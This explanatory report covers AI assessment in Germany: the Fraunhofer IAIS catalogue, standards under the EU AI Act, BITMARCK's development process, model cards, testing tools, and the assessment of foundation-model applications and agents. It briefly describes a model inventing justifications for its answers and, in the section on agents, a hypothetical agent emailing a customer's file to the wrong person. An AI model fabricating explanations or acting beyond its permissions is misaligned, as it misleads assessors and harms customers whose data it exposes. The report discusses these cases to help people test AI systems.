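| Document | Who wrote it | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessment catalogue | Fraunhofer IAIS | Voluntary guide | No |
| Standardisation roadmap, 2022 | DIN and DKE, with more than 570 experts | Plan for future standards | No |
| DIN SPEC 92006 | Temporary consortium under DIN | Voluntary specification | No |
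| MISSION KI quality standard | Fraunhofer IAIS and four partners | Voluntary standard for AI below high risk | No |
| Harmonised European standard | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | Voluntary | Yes, once the Official Journal cites it, for the requirements it covers |

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose tasks include writing standards that support EU laws, according to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence*. The joint committee of DIN and DKE represents German interests in JTC 21. A requirement in DIN SPEC 92006 would gain legal weight only if someone proposed it there, the European experts included it in a standard that the Commission had requested, and the Official Journal cited that standard. DIN and DKE had this route in mind in 2022, when they marked need 03-05 as a contribution to JTC 21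 and to the corresponding international committee.

Providers can show that a high-risk system meets the law without following a harmonised standard, although DIN and DKE expected this to require more technical documentation. The provider's evidence could include a safeguarding argument from the catalogue or measurements from a tool that meets DIN SPEC 92006, but the authorities could still find it insufficient.

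The Act's timetable has also changed. In 2022, DIN and DKE expected the Act to take effect in 2024 or 2025. The version that became law in 2024 set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025, with the harmonised standards behind schedule, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text of the Act before planning around either set of dates, and the Official Journal before relying on any standard.

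## How have companies used the catalogue and its testing tools, and do they suit newer AI?

Until harmonised standards are available, providers have to work out what evidence the AI Act will require. BITMARCK, an IT company that serves German health insurers, prepared for the Act's requirements by building parts of the catalogue into its ordinary development process. It has described the experience in some detail but did not measure whether its AI systems became fairer or more reliable. Fraunhofer IAIS has also developed software for testing AI models and has adapted the catalogue's method to applications built on foundation models. The adaptation is sensible, but it includes no specific procedure for testing AI agents or multiple interacting models.

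### BITMARCK's development process

BITMARCK, whose customers include more than 80 percent of Germany's statutory health insurers, worked with Fraunhofer IAIS on a guide for its development teams. Together, these insurers cover about 35 million people. BITMARCK develops predictive and generative AI to reduce the workload of the insurers' staff, but the law allows it to use the insurers' data only for purposes named in the Social Code. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on the guide. Seven of its eight authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS. The eighth, Sermad Abbas, is a data scientist at BITMARCK and wrote the chapter about the company.

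The guide extends *machine learning operations* (MLOps), the established practices for building, releasing and monitoring machine-learning systems. BITMARCK divides a project into six phases: idea, data evaluation, proof of concept, prototype, first usable product, and pilot or production. Before entering the next phase, a team must satisfy a checklist covering the state of the documents and the measured quality of the system. The company can stop a project early if it is unlikely to reach its goals.

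Each team keeps four kinds of documents:

- The *AI profile* comes from the catalogue. BITMARCK also uses parts of it for a company-wide inventory of AI systems and their risk classes under the AI Act.
- *Architecture diagrams* first show the system's surroundings and then its parts in increasing detail.
- A *datasheet* records which system uses which data for which purpose. BITMARCK replaced a published questionnaire of more than 50 questions with a form made up mostly of checkboxes and tables.
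- *Decision records* document how the team dealt with each risk, who took part and why they decided as they did.

The decision records make the catalogue's kind of risk analysis part of daily work. Helmer, Martens and colleagues had translated the requirements of an AI audit catalogue into the MLOps process of a healthcare IT provider in *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering* (2024), and Fink and colleagues cite that study for BITMARCK's records. In a fictional example, two employees ask during the design phase whether a system uses personal data and could disadvantage a group of people. They rate the risk as medium because wrong decisions could lead to lawsuits, and decide to examine the training data, training process and outputs for bias. Their record refers to three other records that cover this work. At BITMARCK, the resulting tasks go onto the team's normal work list.

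Abbas warns teams not to leave the records until the end of a phase. By then, changing the system could delay the project, so the team might use the records only to justify what it has already done. The same could happen with the catalogue's safeguarding argument, which a developer can also write afterwards. Dated decision records would help an assessor tell whether the risk analysis had influenced the design.

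Lisa Prepens, a data scientist at BITMARCK, said the records were an enormous amount of work at first and some questions had no obvious connection to her project. The next phase was easier because the team knew the procedure and could build on its earlier answers. Fink and colleagues want to reduce the work further by replacing some records with standard company processes.

The people who designed and introduced the approach also conclude that it has already become an effective framework for developing trustworthy AI, but they give no figures for hours spent or faults found. BITMARCK introduced the guide in one team before extending it to others, which would have been a good opportunity to compare teams with and without it. The guide is also part of the company's internal quality management. It can help a team prepare for an outside audit or certification, but it does not replace either.

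### A shorter alternative

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, called the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI they knew, but said its size can make it cumbersome to use. They also objected that it sorts measures by dimension, while developers work in stages, so someone preparing data has to look through all six dimensions to find every measure that concerns data. The team came from the carmaker Audi, the University of Stuttgart and two Fraunhofer institutes other than IAIS.

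They proposed four "cards" that follow the stages of development:

| Card | Examples of what the developer records |
|---|---|
| Use case | The problem, the planned solution, the risks, and why a simpler method is not enough |
| Data | Sources, coverage of likely situations, and the division into training and test data |
| Model | The reasons for choosing it, the minimum performance required, and tests in real conditions |
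| Operation | Monitoring, responsibilities, updates, and how people can overrule the system |

Many entries also name the relevant article of the draft AI Act and further reading.

Brajovic and colleagues spoke to certification experts, developers and employees affected by new AI systems. The certification bodies wanted developers to justify using AI at all, which the draft Act did not explicitly require. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development so that they could see that the system worked, but they also wanted to understand the reasons for its decisions. Each card therefore has an entry on involving the people affected. Because certifiers and employees want different things, a company could satisfy an auditor with good documentation while the staff who have to use the system still distrust it.

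The paper also helps with practical questions such as how large a test set should be. Its formula is n ≈ z²p(1 − p)/ε², where n is the number of test cases, p the expected error rate and ε the acceptable margin of error. For 99% confidence, z is 2.58. The hypothetical bank's retrained model in the earlier example was 84% accurate, just below its 85% target. To know that accuracy to within one percentage point, the bank would need 2.58² × 0.16 × 0.84 / 0.01², or about 8,900 test applicants. With only 1,000, the margin would be about three points, and the true accuracy could easily be above the target. The formula assumes that the test applicants are representative of real ones.

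The cards are easier to navigate than the catalogue, but they do not fully replace it. They guide documentation, so a company that wanted a verdict would still need a rule for reaching one. The operation card also refers readers back to the catalogue for many of its entries. Brajovic and colleagues tried their approach on three use cases, but for confidentiality they published an invented example, a bicycle factory. Readers therefore cannot check how well the cards worked in a real company.

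Fink and colleagues do not cite this criticism, but their guide partly addresses it by also telling developers what to do at each stage. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes another way to make a long list of requirements manageable, by putting a different certification scheme into Jira, a common project management program, and adding automated tests of the AI models.

### How the testing tools work

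Documents don't help much with a fault that nobody has noticed, such as the emotion recogniser's low confidence in the Graz trials. Headecke and colleagues, who are researchers at the institute itself, propose three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an examiner checks documentation, for instance with the catalogue. The second level adds technical tests by a qualified examiner, and the third adds a formal argument that the developer has reduced all AI risks. In 2023 such arguments were still a research topic for many models.

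Several of their tools look for faults that an average hides. For example, a detector might find 9,500 of the 10,000 cars in a set of test images (95%) but only 80 of the 200 orange ones (40%). *Semantic testing* reveals such weaknesses by measuring performance separately for properties that people understand, such as colour. This requires a record of every car's colour. Because real data sets often lack such details, testers frequently use computer-generated images, although a model may make different mistakes on real photographs.

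*ScrutinAI* helps an analyst who does not yet know which property matters. It is mainly for models that process images, and the analyst works in four steps:

1. The analyst explores the model's predictions together with other information about each image, using tables, charts and text searches.
2. A pattern in the errors suggests a hypothesis, for example that the detector misses orange cars.
3. The analyst selects the relevant images and examines them more closely, perhaps comparing orange cars in sunlight and in shade.
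4. The findings go to the developers or start another round of analysis.

Headecke and colleagues illustrate the tool with a neural network that analyses CT scans. The screen shows performance statistics next to the scans, so a medical expert can look for causes that a programmer would miss. The tool's main limitation is that its findings depend on the analyst's knowledge and on the information recorded about the images.

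*RuleCreator* automates part of this search for data in tables. It looks for combinations of properties that often occur with a failure and writes them as if-then rules. For example, it might find that a speech recogniser often fails if the speaker is male and has a Frisian accent. The user decides how many failures a rule must explain and how many false alarms it may cause. The hypothetical bank could use it to look for groups of creditworthy applicants whom its model rejects. Since a search through many combinations will find some patterns by chance, the bank should check any rule on new data.

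A *fuzzing* tool creates new test cases by randomly changing existing ones. It keeps a changed case if the model gets it wrong or if the case covers more of the model's possible internal states than earlier tests did. One measure of this coverage is how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests have strongly activated. Headecke and colleagues suggest that such a measure can indicate when testing is complete enough. That claim needs caution, because a test set could activate most neurons and still contain no pictures of a snowy road.

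The institute has also developed Wasserstein Dropout, a method for estimating a model's uncertainty. In one street scene used to illustrate uncertainty estimates, a system detects four objects, but two of the detections are false. Those two have high uncertainty, so the system can filter them out. A single scene does not show how often the same filter would remove a real pedestrian.

A sixth tool, *AIBench*, compares several models over repeated test runs and checks whether the differences between them are statistically significant. Headecke and colleagues want to combine all these tools on one platform that stores the versions of the model, data and tools used, so that another examiner can repeat a test. They present research demonstrations and illustrations of the tools, but no results from a company. They also recommend that companies work closely with testing experts to adapt the tools,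 which is reasonable advice, though the institute sells that kind of help.

For monitoring after release, Fink and colleagues recommend using standard statistical tests to compare incoming data with earlier data. A large difference can trigger an alarm or retraining. This would be useful to the bank, which may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays but can see within weeks that its applicants have become much younger. An alarm would mean only that the model might have become less accurate, so the bank would still have to check whether it had.

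### Applications built on foundation models

Because developers can use a foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, for an open-ended number of tasks, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, argue that nobody can prove such a model trustworthy in general. The risks also depend on the use. The same ability to recognise people could switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless train. They therefore keep the catalogue's principle of assessing the application, and recommend six steps:

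1. Define the task and the permitted inputs.
2. Analyse the risks of this use and set measurable targets.
3. Choose a suitable foundation model.
4. Select data for adapting and testing the application.
5. Develop the application and test it against the targets.
6. Monitor it in operation.

Assessors usually have no access to the data the provider used to train the model. Mock and colleagues suggest that assessors instead use the provider's public information, benchmarks and their own test data. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Benchmarks help a company choose a model, but a model that summarises news articles well may still miss the decisive clause in a legal text. Without access to the training data, an assessor also cannot rule out that it included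 the benchmark answers.

The company's own tests are therefore the most important evidence. One of the white paper's examples is software that extracts information from job applications. It must treat applicants fairly, keep their data confidential and not invent qualifications. An assessor could write 200 fictional applications, leave the certificates out of half of them, and count how often the software reports a missing certificate as present. The assessor could then change only the applicants' names and see whether the results changed. Neither test requires knowing how the provider trained the model.

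Asking the model to explain its answers is less useful because, as Mock and colleagues point out, it can invent a justification just as it can invent a fact. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change the output, so an assessor should test several wordings of the same instruction.

Mock and colleagues suggest combining the results for different dimensions into a weighted sum, with weights that reflect the risks of the application. This part of their method fits poorly with the catalogue, because very good accuracy can then make up for poor data protection. Under the catalogue's final rule, an application fails if its risk in any dimension is unacceptable. The two approaches are compatible if the company first rejects every model that misses a minimum requirement and uses the sum only to choose among the rest.

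Mock and colleagues also expect that a systematic approach will keep the extra work to a minimum and that better acceptance will more than make up for it. They offer no cost figures or company case to support this. Their chapter on the AI Act is based on a draft from June 2023, so it is no longer a reliable guide to the law. The six steps do not depend on that draft and remain useful.

### Agents and interacting models

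An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking actions. According to Mock and colleagues, the foundation model generates a request to another program, which might search a database or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. An application can also use additional foundation models.

Mock and colleagues list agents that develop in unexpected ways as a risk to human autonomy and control. They recommend testing during operation, because nobody can guarantee in advance how outside systems will behave, but they do not explain how to design or evaluate a test of an agent. The catalogue's general steps still apply to an agent, but most of the tests described in the white paper compare an output with a correct answer. An agent could give the bank's customer the correct answer but email the customer's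 file to the wrong person along the way. To catch this, an assessor has to check every action the agent takes and what it has permission to do.

The 2026 white paper offers a little more on several models that work together in a fixed order. BITMARCK's architecture diagrams show how a system exchanges data with other systems, including other AI systems. Fink and colleagues also list integration tests, which check whether components work together, and tests of the whole system in realistic conditions. They describe each type of test in one sentence and do not explain how to combine results for separate models into one judgement.

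At the hypothetical bank, one model reads payslips and another scores applicants. A diagram would at least show the assessor where an error could pass from the first model to the second. The assessor could then run German and foreign payslips with identical incomes through both models and compare the final decisions. This test could reveal the models' combined error, but the bank would have to design it without detailed guidance from either white paper.
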